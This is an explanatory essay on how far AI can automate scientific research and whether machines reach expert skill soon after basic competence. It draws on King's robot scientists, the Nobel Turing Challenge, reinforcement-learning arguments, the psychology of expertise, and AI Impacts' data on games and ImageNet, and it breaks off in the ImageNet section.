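# How far AI can automate scientific discovery, and whether expertise follows quickly once a machine is competent

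## What does it mean to automate science, and what is claimed about skill?

Automating science means handing research work from people to machines. The machine may be software that analyses measurements, a robot that moves samples around a laboratory, or a system that proposes an explanation, tests it and uses the result to decide what to try next. The ambition is nearly as old as artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1960s and 1970s a Stanford group built DENDRAL, a program for analysing mass spectrometer data, and hoped to make instruments that could look for life on Mars by themselves. Ross King, a professor of machine intelligence, recalls in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that this was beyond the technology of the day. King's group later built Adam, a laboratory robot that in 2009 became, by the group's account, the first machine to form new scientific hypotheses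 and confirm them by experiment.

How much of science a machine can do without help is a separate question from how well it does it. Chess gives some reason for optimism about skill, because programs that started out weak eventually beat the world champion. Machines may likewise come to surpass the best scientists, perhaps quickly once they are competent. Testing that idea is easier once we know what work there is to automate and what people who make the comparison with chess have claimed.

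### The steps of research

Research begins with problem choice, or deciding which question is worth asking. The biologist Shinya Yamanaka, for example, wanted to turn mature cells back into stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) uses this case because the goal was clear and its medical value obvious.

The next step is hypothesis generation, which means proposing a new, testable answer. Yamanaka began his search in biological data on the computer and ended with four proteins that control which genes are active. King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, in *Automating Science* (2018), point out that most hypotheses in modern biology are plain statements of fact, such as "this gene encodes that enzyme", rather than general laws. Scientists often reach them by abduction, reasoning back from an observation to a fact that would explain it. If existing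 knowledge (T) and the hypothesis (H) together imply an observable result (O), such as a strain of yeast growing in a given medium, the experimenter tests the hypothesis by checking whether O happens.

Experimental design is the choice of what to test and in what order. King gave his robots an exact objective for this step, which was to choose the series of experiments with the lowest expected cost of eliminating every hypothesis but one. Execution is the physical work of mixing, heating, growing and measuring. Analysis turns the readings into a result, for instance that two strains grow at different rates and that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Interpretation is judging whether the result makes the hypothesis more or less probable, and whether anything odd deserves a second look.

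Real projects don't always follow this order. Kitano also describes the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed it and worked out how to make the film reliably, and he and two colleagues went on to find the conditions under which such a material conducts. The error in execution had produced a new research problem, which a machine that followed its instructions perfectly and discarded failed runs would have missed.

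### Tools, assistants and systems that run the cycle

A tool does one step, such as picking out the faint signs of planets in data from the Kepler space telescope. Astronomers decide what to look for and what a find would mean. An assistant helps with several steps while a person stays in charge. For example, Coscientist, a system from Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, plans chemical reactions with a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) and carries them out on robotic equipment.

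Other systems run the cycle on their own. Software proposes an experiment, machines perform it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers call this a closed-loop laboratory, or a robot scientist when they mean the whole system. King also calls it an "AI Scientist".

*A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* was published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In it, King and Hector Zenil borrow a finer scale from the car industry, which grades self-driving from zero to five. Level Zero is science with no automation.

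| Level | The machine's part | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Calculates or sorts data | Describe the problem in full | Planet-hunting in Kepler data |
| Two | Does one important part of the cycle | Build the model and do the rest | Weather forecasting |
| Three | Selects or generates models | Supply the hypotheses and possible solutions | Theorem provers, arguably |
| Four | Generates and explores hypotheses in a closed loop | Supply the initial information and data | Robot scientists |
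| Five | Everything | Nothing | None when they wrote |

A Level Four system can still be a long way from full autonomy. King and colleagues concede that Adam and its successor Eve, a robot that searches for drugs, are "very far from being autonomous agents seeking out their own scientific problems", and people chose the problems they worked on. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King said that most automated systems optimise something, such as a battery material, and don't test hypotheses. He considers this optimisation useful but not necessarily science. He thought AI would eventually generate research questions itself, but said "we're not close to that at the moment".

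Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, describes the same progression as three waves in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*. The first is today's assistants, the second is systems that develop and evaluate their own hypotheses from literature and data, and the third is models that ask their own questions and run their own experiments.

These scales measure how much of the work people have handed over to a machine, not how skilled the machine is. Adam ran its own cycle but did modest science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does one step so well that its makers shared a Nobel Prize, yet King and Zenil aren't sure whether to put it at Level One, Two or Three.

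### King's argument from chess

King has made much the same argument about skill for years. In a version published in 2018, he and his colleagues argued that ability in science lies on a continuum, like ability in chess, which runs from novices to grandmasters. They placed the simple research of Adam and Eve near the bottom, most human scientists in the middle, and Newton and Einstein at the top. If so, they argued, better technology and a better understanding of science will probably produce "ever-smarter robot scientists".

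They claim only that scientific skill lies on a continuum and that machines are moving up it, and they don't say how fast. The one forecast they quote in support is a slow one, from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who expects the best physicist to be a machine in a hundred years' time.

King and Zenil rely more on history. Game-playing programs, they write, "began playing poorly and went on to easily beat the human world champions", and AI for science may follow the same path. "Easily" describes the margin of victory, not how long the programs took to achieve it. In the Robohub interview, King says that if there is no sharp cutoff between what current technology can do and what Einstein or Darwin did, nothing stops machines from getting better and better, and they will overtake humans "sooner or later".

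King is just as vague about timing elsewhere. In his early article for Scientific American, he wrote that robots would "gradually" take a greater role in science. In an interview with Ohlsson (2024), *He wants to teach robots to do Nobel Prize-level research*, he said AI scientists would become better than humans "in the longer term". In 2025 he called Nobel-level AI almost certain but left open whether it would take 50 years or 10. He does not make the stronger claim in any of these texts that a machine will become very skilled soon after it reaches competence, and that claim needs its own argument.

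Even the modest version has weaknesses. A single rating can measure a chess player's strength, but King and Zenil themselves say there are no universally accepted criteria for judging how original or relevant a discovery is. King and colleagues also describe robot scientists as having a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities: tireless and exact at repetitive work and logic, but poor at adapting to surprises. Such a machine is hard to place at one point on a line between a student and Newton, because it may be better than a beginner at statistics but not at judgement.

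The continuum might also have a gap between normal and revolutionary science. After Adam's results appeared, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams wrote to *Science* to doubt that machines could go beyond what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which works within an accepted framework, *Communications of the ACM* reported. King and colleagues accept that existing robots can't do revolutionary science, which replaces the framework, but reply that very few human scientists can either. That is a fair reply, and it shows that a machine could match most working scientists without starting a revolution. It doesn't show that the continuum extends from there to Einstein, which is the part in dispute.

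Chess is also easier to learn than science, and Kitano lists three differences. The the number of positions in a game is finite, while the space of possible hypotheses is open-ended and possibly infinite. The record of a game is exact, but scientific descriptions are often vague or wrong. Testing a hypothesis also usually takes time and money, because a person or machine has to do the experiment. Kitano thinks engineers can manage all three difficulties. King sees one advantage in science, which is that scientists don't face an opponent trying to deceive them, as people do in business or war.

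### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, has made the top of the scale a goal. In 2016 he challenged researchers to build an AI system that could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and in a 2021 paper he formally set out the project, the Nobel Turing Challenge. Its goal is AI that carries out research autonomously, makes major discoveries and wins "a Nobel Prize by 2050".

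Kitano splits this into two goals. The first is a system that does research with a high degree of autonomy and so makes discoveries at scale, rather than a single lucky find. The second is a system that chooses strategically what to study and can explain the value, methods and reasoning of its discoveries to people. Kitano therefore requires the system to choose its own problems, whereas humans choose them for King's robots.

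A paper from the Cabinet Office of Japan explains that "AI which makes scientific discoveries" would be too vague a target, and that the condition "autonomously" means a data-analysis system alone would not count as success. The Nobel Prize is a symbol, since only living people, organisations and institutions can receive one at present. Kitano's test of success draws more on Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a human. On slides published by the National Academies of the United States, Kitano imagines the Nobel Committee giving the prize to an AI system without noticing that the winner isn't a human scientist. He adds that the goal doesn't imply that machines will make all major discoveries, only that some of their discoveries should reach Nobel level.

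### Measuring how fast skill grows

"Getting good" at science can refer to different levels of skill. *Basic competence* is performing a task about as well as a trained human beginner in the field. *Expert level* is performing it as well as the best human specialists. The *human range* is the span between basic competence and the best human. Each term applies to a particular task, so one system can be an expert at reading protein data and incompetent at planning an experiment.

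*Crossing time* is the calendar time the state of the art takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top, however many systems contribute. *Training time* is how long one learning system takes to go from no skill to its final skill.

In chess, the crossing time, which is how long machines took to go from beginner to champion, was far longer than the training time of a later program. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a member of its team told Scientific American that this had taken the field 50 years of development. Some of those years went into programs too weak to challenge a beginner, so the crossing time was shorter than 50 years, but it was still decades. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, says in *Far from being just a game* that the company's AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, beat the strongest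 existing chess computer in 2017 after a few hours of training. Those hours don't show how quickly a field can go from beginner to champion, because they came twenty years after machines had passed the best human and exclude all the work that went into the learning method and the chips.

The same mistake is easy to make about science. King and Roberts, writing for the OECD in 2018, note that a human scientist needs over 20 years of education and training, while robots can absorb knowledge directly from each other. This is a real advantage once one expert machine exists, but it doesn't show how long the first will take to develop.

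### Three readings of the claim

"Machines will become expert scientists" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The claim that science can be automated can mean that machines will eventually surpass the best human scientists, which is King's view. Only a permanent barrier below that level would make this false. Slow progress can't count against it, however long it lasts, because it has no deadline, but the Challenge does set a date.

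The claim about skill can also mean that the crossing time, from matching a trained beginner to matching the best specialist, is short. Checking this requires the dates when the best machine reached each level on each task. King and Kitano's programme doesn't depend on a short crossing time. If Adam's work in 2009 counts as beginner's science, which is debatable, and a machine reaches Nobel level in 2050, the crossing will have taken 41 years, which is no faster than in chess.

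The claim about skill can also mean that expertise in single tasks adds up to expertise in discovery. This might be false even if machines moved quickly from competent to expert on every task we measure, because errors in one step can spoil the next, and even a flawless experiment teaches us little if the question is unimportant. Scientific American reported in October 2025 that Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues had tested 57 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and found that they completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects only 1% of the time. Compounding errors could explain a gap of that size, since a project of thirteen steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, would succeed about 1% of the time. If that were the whole explanation, making each step more reliable would close the gap, but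 this wouldn't be enough if the agents also lack some ability that no single task tests.

Chess is not much help with this last reading, because a chess program has only one task. A program that could only play chess beat the world champion, though people had believed this would require general intelligence. King told Robohub that he doesn't know whether a machine could likewise be a genius at physics and know nothing of poetry or history. His interviewer's instinct was that such a machine would fall short, because everything is so interlinked. King replied that people used to think the same about chess, and that human intuition isn't very good at these things.

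## Why would expertise follow quickly once a machine is competent?

The best machines in a field may spend decades below the level of a trained beginner, then reach expert level within a few years. One possible explanation is that they improve at a steady pace, and the gap between beginner and expert is small compared with the full range of ability. Another is that progress speeds up once a machine is competent, because a machine that sometimes succeeds can learn from its successes. Both explanations rest on assumptions that fit some sciences better than others, and psychologists who study human experts have a fairly good idea which sciences those are.

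### How wide is the human range?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds better than any human's. People misjudge the scale, he argued, by putting the two at opposite ends. A machine that moved up this scale at a steady rate would spend many years below every human and then pass all of them in a short time.

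The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three speeds for the step from human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, gives as decades or centuries, months or years, and minutes to days. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay against his view, takes the fastest of these as the one his wider argument needs. Bostrom was writing about general intelligence and about machines far beyond any person. The claim about scientific skill is smaller, since it concerns one task at a time and stops at the best human, but it borrows the same reasoning, which comes down to a division:

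crossing time = width of the human range ÷ yearly rate of progress

Width and rate have to be in the same units, and the choice of units can greatly change the forecast. Suppose a trained beginner misidentifies 20% of cells under a microscope and the best specialist misidentifies 2%. The best machine misidentified 80% two years ago, 40% last year and 20% today, so it has just reached basic competence. In percentage points, it has improved by 30 points a year and has 18 to go, so it should match the specialist in about seven months. But its error rate has also halved every year, and getting from 20% to 2% takes 3.3 halvings, or 3.3 years. The second forecast is more than five times as long as the first, though both use the same record. The formula is right only on a scale where progress is steady, and nobody knows in advance which scale that is.

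Whether the human range is "narrow" also depends on the units. In percentage points, a specialist with 2% errors has almost no room to improve, and the human range covers most of the distance from beginner to perfection. Measured in halvings of the error rate, improvement has no upper limit, and going from 2% to 0.2% is as big a step as the whole human range. Once machines have crossed that range in some field, we can calculate the crossing time from the dates without choosing a scale.

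Kaj Sotala's paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first drafted in 2016, reports biological evidence that Yudkowsky uses. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so big gains in ability can't always require exponentially more hardware. Size can't fully explain the gains either, because evolution can enlarge a brain quickly, and if that had been enough, getting from chimpanzee to human would have taken less time. This evidence is about the gap between species. A novice chemist and a great one have nearly the same brain and differ largely in what they have learned, so we can infer little from brain size about how hard it is for a novice to become a great chemist.

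Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in results. Sotala cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 people in the United States who were around the top 1% in ability. In the lowest quarter of this group, 0.4% got tenure at a leading university, compared with 3% in the highest quarter. The share with patents was 3.8% in the lowest quarter, 7.5% in the highest, and 19% among people selected as one in 10,000 in ability.

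Sotala's better argument is that the top of the human range shouldn't be a special point for machines. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of signals between neurons all limit human intelligence, but they don't affect how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at the same level where these limits stop us. This is a reason to expect that a machine won't stall at the human maximum, but not that it will get there quickly.

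A machine that learns by copying people can become more accurate than the people it copies, though it might still stall as it approaches the level of the best, because it has fewer people to copy. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores. He then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments and tried the models on new cases. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They had no extra information, but they weighed the evidence the same way every time, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Removing that inconsistency is an easy way for a machine to improve, but it can happen only once and adds no new knowledge.

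### Copies and quick trials

There are reasons to think that the rate of progress, the other half of the formula, would rise after a machine became competent. One is that a second copy of a program needs only hardware, while a second human expert needs years of training. Salamon (2011), writing from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, added that developers can edit and test variants of an AI with the speed and precision of editing software. She noted that human scientists already vary a good deal in research ability, and that developers could search a larger space of variations much faster.

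She also described a feedback loop in which, once an AI is better at designing AI than the team that built it, each improvement makes it better at making further improvements. Bostrom describes a similar point, the "crossover", after which the machine itself provides most of the input to further progress. This could shorten the time from competence to expertise in every field at once, but only after machines are very good at AI research. It can't explain why a machine that is only competent at chemistry would soon become an expert.

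Copying is available much earlier, but it adds workers without making any of them more skilled. The copies can get through more work and divide a large question between them. Sotala thinks this could be a major advantage, since a human investigating one part of a problem tends to lose track of the rest. He points to a forecasting tournament in which people scored their predictions on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. Working in teams improved scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. The gain was useful but modest, and he suspects it would be larger for machines, because the human team members each had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write. Getting expert answers from many beginners also requires someone who can tell which answers are good.

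### Two hundred attempts at a problem

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. So the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system solves a hard problem on only 2% of attempts, the chance that it fails 200 times in a row is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. So 200 attempts have about a 98% chance of including a correct answer. With a verifier, such as a program that checks proofs, the system can test each answer and submit one that passes. This raises its success rate from 2% to about 98% without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

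Without a verifier, the same system has 200 answers, of which about four are right, and it has to pick one. If it picks at random, it is right 2% of the time, the same as if it had tried once. Picking the most common answer can help when the wrong answers are scattered and the right ones agree, but it is worse than picking at random when most attempts make the same mistake.

Imperfect verifiers fall between these extremes, and surprisingly close to the bad one when correct answers are rare. Suppose a check passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Of 200 answers, it will pass the four that are right and about ten that are wrong, so only 29% of the answers it passes are right. If it passes only 1% of wrong answers, that figure rises to 67%. A referee who skims a paper and finds it plausible is probably a worse check than either.

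The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same independent 2% chance. A system might instead average 2% because it always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the other 98. In that case, 200 attempts at each problem would solve no more than one attempt. And if the chance per attempt is 0.01%, as it might well be for a machine below basic competence, 200 attempts find an answer only about 2% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 30,000 attempts, which is feasible for a computer checking proofs but not for a laboratory that has to grow cells for each attempt.

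### Learning from verified successes

So far the system has needed 200 times the work to succeed. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, can reduce the number of attempts it needs. The system makes many attempts and the verifier marks them. A training program then adjusts the system's internal numbers so that the choices made in successful attempts become slightly more likely, and those made in failed attempts slightly less. The cycle then repeats with a slightly higher p. If all goes well, the system eventually solves on the first attempt problems it used to solve once in fifty attempts.

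The process needs some successes to start. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, a batch of 200 gives the program about four successes to reinforce. If the chance is 0.01%, about 98% of batches contain none. Every attempt in those batches gets the same score, zero, so the program has no basis for preferring one to another.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the system makes a single choice, which is right with probability p, and each training step adjusts the system in the direction that raises p fastest. In a standard version of this learner, p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the learning signal is weak when almost every attempt gets the same mark. The other arises because the same adjustment changes a probability less when it is near zero or one. Going from 0.01% to 2% then takes nearly 10,000 units of training,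 while going from 2% to 98% takes about 114. The system therefore takes almost 90 times as long to become slightly competent as it then takes to become nearly perfect.

Actual training is more complicated, since tasks have many steps and trainers can give credit for partial success. The figure of 90 is not an estimate for any real science. But this argument is the best reason to expect a threshold at basic competence, because it explains both the long wait before the threshold and the quick rise after it.

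Trainers can shorten the wait by first having a system imitate people, as AlphaGo's developers did with records of human Go games before the program played against itself. They can also start with easier problems, as in Sotala's example of a piano teacher who asks a student to practise the right hand, then the left, then both together. AlphaZero didn't need human games because, when a program plays itself, one side usually wins however badly both play, but a chemist trying to make a new compound may fail at every attempt.

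The threshold depends on the problem as well as the machine. A system that succeeds 2% of the time on textbook exercises may succeed 0% of the time on an open question, and mastering the exercises will help only if what it learned carries over. Reaching expert level quickly therefore requires something like a series of problems of increasing difficulty, with a verifier for each and no jump so large that the success rate drops to zero. The verifiers also have to be accurate. With the check that passes 5% of wrong answers, 71% of the rewarded answers in the example would be wrong, and training would teach the system to make mistakes that pass the check.

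### What human experts have learned

Sotala wanted to know how far and how fast machines could surpass people. He found that AI research had no precise theory of how a system acquires ability, so he turned to the psychology of human experts. In his account, experts have built up mental representations that let them see at once what kind of situation they are in and what matters about it, and simulate what would happen if they took different actions.

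Klein's studies of firefighters show the two working together. In one case, a lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The room was also too hot for a small fire and, given the heat, too quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but a better explanation is that the fire didn't fit his detailed idea of how kitchen fires behave.

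Experts usually consider only a few options. Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually thought of just one, not the two the researchers had expected. The commanders then imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Chess masters do something similar, using a stock of patterns that researchers estimate at between 50,000 and 100,000. Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If they are right, a machine could learn intuition from enough examples.

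Sotala thinks machines can improve on both parts. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units, already finds the useful features in data without an engineer having to list them, much as a human expert learns what to look at. Reinforcement learning systems learn to estimate how promising a situation is, which resembles a diver's sense of how a good dive feels. For simulation, he cites Klein's finding that people can handle about three causal factors and six steps in their heads; computer models can have tens of thousands of variables.

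His evidence that better simulation would help comes from the same forecasting tournament. In the first year its best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 when the others scored 0.37, and by the end of the second year they had reached 0.07. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. One of them, Bill Flack, had to forecast whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first checked whether polonium could still be detected after several years, then listed the ways it could have got into the remains, including contamination after death, and investigated each one. A machine could give each possibility to a separate copy of itself to investigate.

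The superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, and Sotala infers that modest improvements in simulation could bring large gains. The same evidence could equally suggest that knowing *which* factors matter is more important than being able to handle many of them. Adding memory won't supply that knowledge, and Sotala himself warns that human working memory isn't like the memory chips in a computer. Differences between people may come from how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant, which would make those differences a matter of software.

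He is therefore cautious about speed. Progress beyond human level could be very fast if it only required larger simulations and more copies working in parallel, but slower if it required new ideas. He says that we can't rule out the rapid development of significant abilities, which is a much weaker claim than saying we should expect it.

### Where experience produces expertise

People can spend a whole career at something and not get much better at it. Kahneman and Klein both recognized this, Klein after studying the successes of firefighters and Kahneman after seeing his own judgment fail. Kahneman had begun in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He felt just as sure even after the training school's figures showed that his assessments were almost worthless, and he later named this the "illusion of validity".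 He and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

They agreed on two conditions for it. The work must be in a high-validity domain, where cues a person can observe have stable links to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those links through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A burning building gives signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. A share price gives no such signs, since traders would already have acted on any that were public. The links need not be certain. Poker is a high-validity game because good bets pay off on average, even though any one may lose.

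Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt their tongues to confirm his hunches and didn't wash his hands between patients.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Sorted by what they deal with, those on his two lists look like this:

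| What they deal with | Experience produces expertise | Experience produces little expertise |
|---|---|---|
| The physical and natural world | Astronomers, physicists, weather forecasters, test pilots, photo interpreters, and judges of soil, grain and livestock | None listed |
| Games, numbers and accounts | Chess masters, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts | None listed |
| People | None listed | Psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, counsellors, court judges, parole officers, admissions officers, personnel selectors, lie-detector examiners, behavioural researchers |
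| Markets, world affairs and fate | None listed | Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, astrologers |

Astronomers, physicists and mathematicians become experts with experience, but behavioural researchers apparently don't. The type of work affects whether experience builds expertise. A weather forecaster does much the same task every day and learns the next day whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never find out whether she was right.

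Whole professions are too broad a category, however, because expertise can vary between tasks within one. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for instance, are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. A physicist may well be an expert at finding errors in a calculation, which she can check in an afternoon, but not at choosing a research problem, because she might need twenty years to learn whether she chose well. People are therefore likely to learn problem choice slowly from experience, and so are machines.

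Validity can change over time. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory that told them what to measure. He expects machines to find usable cues where people can't, and cites a program that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. Kahneman and Klein would partly agree, since they say people are good at finding simple, reliable cues but poor at finding weak ones and using them consistently. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, simple formulas beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8.

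Where experience doesn't help, the best human is hardly better than a beginner, so a machine can cross the human range almost at once. Philip Tetlock, who studied political forecasts for fifteen years, found that highly educated experts were no better at long-range predictions than untrained newspaper readers. A program that matched those experts would have reached "expert level" while predicting as poorly as the untrained readers, so a short crossing time is impressive only where human experts are good.

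### When expertise should come quickly

Putting these arguments together gives a narrower claim than the one we started with. We should expect expertise to follow soon after competence where:

- there are stable patterns to learn;
- a verifier can judge attempts quickly, cheaply and correctly;
- the machine already succeeds often enough for training to begin.

Where one of these is missing, there is no particular reason to expect speed.

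How quickly expertise follows depends mostly on how long the machine waits for each result. It learns in rounds, since it has to see how one batch of attempts went before it can make a better one. Suppose it needs 1,000 rounds to go from competent to expert. The waiting adds up to about 17 minutes if each result takes a second, but about 19 years if each takes a week because cells have to grow. Running more copies of the machine allows more attempts per round, which may reduce the number of rounds, but it doesn't shorten the wait in each one.

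Like AlphaZero's few hours, those 17 minutes include only training time, not the work of inventing the method and building the verifier. If a machine becomes competent by a method that can't take it further, someone has to find a better one, and the argument sets no limit on how long that takes. The prediction works best for a machine that became competent by learning and can keep learning the same way.

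The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives the main reason to expect slow learning in most of science. He argues that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time, so even a very intelligent machine would have to learn over an extended period. Sotala reports this objection and replies that a learner can also get feedback from records. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They cover up the grandmaster's next move, guess it, and then look, so they get immediate feedback even from games played decades ago. A machine could do the same with a vast number of records at once.

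Sotala admits that chess and Go are special because a computer can simulate them perfectly. A machine can't discover how people behave by simulating them, since the simulation would only reflect its existing assumptions, but it can test its predictions against the enormous amount of human conversation online. He thinks a machine could master mathematics and software security with almost no contact with the outside world. Theorem-proving programs of the time could identify valid steps in a proof but not choose the useful ones, and he suggested that reinforcement learning might supply that intuition. He concedes that physics would probably require new experiments.

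That concession covers much of natural science. Predicting the hidden results of old experiments is excellent training for a machine, and could take it through a century of chemistry without any new experiments. But an archive holds only the experiments that people chose to do, and it tends to leave out the ones that failed. A machine training on it can catch up with human knowledge as fast as its computers allow, which supports Sotala's view. When the machine proposes a compound that nobody has made, however, it has no recorded result to check against and must wait for the reaction to be run.

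## How long did machines take to go from beginner to champion in games and image recognition?

Crossing time is easiest to measure in games, because players have ratings and people keep records of matches. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, worked out when the best machine reached the bottom and the top of the human range in chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and image recognition. It also has a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs.

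| Task | Machine reaches the lower benchmark | Machine reaches the upper benchmark | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: beginner | 2006: above the best human rating | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: beginner | 1994: roughly level with the champion | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987: beginner | 2017: above the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: beginner | 2018: strong professional | About 20 |
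| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: just below a specialist | 2016: level with specialists | 20 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2012: untrained person | 2015: one trained person | 3 |

### Where the dates come from

Chess has the best data. Its players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a match between them will go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, as the best human's. It uses 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902, as the end date rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. The start date, 1957, is less certain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for his estimate that a program played at about 800 that year. By these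 dates, the crossing took 49 years, or 40 if it ended with Deep Blue's win.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about how strong the early programs were, because they rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. It is clearer when programs overtook the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

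The draughts dates are rougher, and AI Impacts warns in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in English draughts* (2020) that they come mostly from Wikipedia. Arthur Samuel's program was probably at least as good as a beginner by 1956, when he showed it on television. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, but he then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, and Chinook never beat him.

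StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, puts the start date at 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought it had been possible for a program to beat a new player since then. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0. MaNa was about 13th in that year's championship standings. That match was played in the sequel, StarCraft II, so the start and end dates are for different games.

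It isn't clear that AlphaStar won through better strategy, either. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counted the commands each side gave during fights. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 a minute, while AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, with no wasted clicks. It could also see the whole map at once. A version that had to move its view around like a human player lost to MaNa in January 2019, though it had trained for only half as long. By October 2019, AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). By that measure, it had still not surpassed the best human players.

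Poker shows how much the choice of end point can matter. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, put the time from better than average to superhuman at 18 years in limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It counts from a 1997 program to 2015, when a program became unbeatable. But a program from 2007 had already beaten a team of professionals, and stopping there would cut the time to about ten years.

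### Forty-two points a year

The chess figures give an average speed:

(2882 − 800) ÷ 49 ≈ 42 Elo points a year

A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. By this measure, the programs improved steadily, without a sudden jump from novice to champion. With a lead of 42 points, each year's best program would, on average, have scored about 56% against the previous year's best, and about 92% against the best program of ten years before.

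Programs did not take far longer to reach beginner level than to go from beginner to champion, which is evidence against the human range being narrow. The first chess program that could play a complete game seems to have already played about as well as a beginner. StarCraft programs apparently reached that level almost immediately, and draughts programs took about five years. A person who has just learned the rules is admittedly an easy opponent for a machine that has them built in, but going from beginner to champion still took programs a long time.

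AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses such cases to argue against Yudkowsky's picture, in which the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence. It also responds to the point that human brains are nearly identical. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to design. Similarly, small harmful mutations could make people differ widely in ability, which would tell us little about how hard it is to build something as good as the best of them.

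### Three years on ImageNet

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the only case that fits the narrow-range view. In its annual contest, a program got five guesses at what each photograph showed, out of 1,000 categories, and was marked correct if any guess was right.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its lower human benchmark on five people, a mix of the researchers and their friends, who took the test with no time limit and had a median error rate of 19%. The upper benchmark is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators in an earlier study. The best program had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010. A network now known as AlexNet cut this to 15.3% in 2012, and another network reached 4.5% in 2015.

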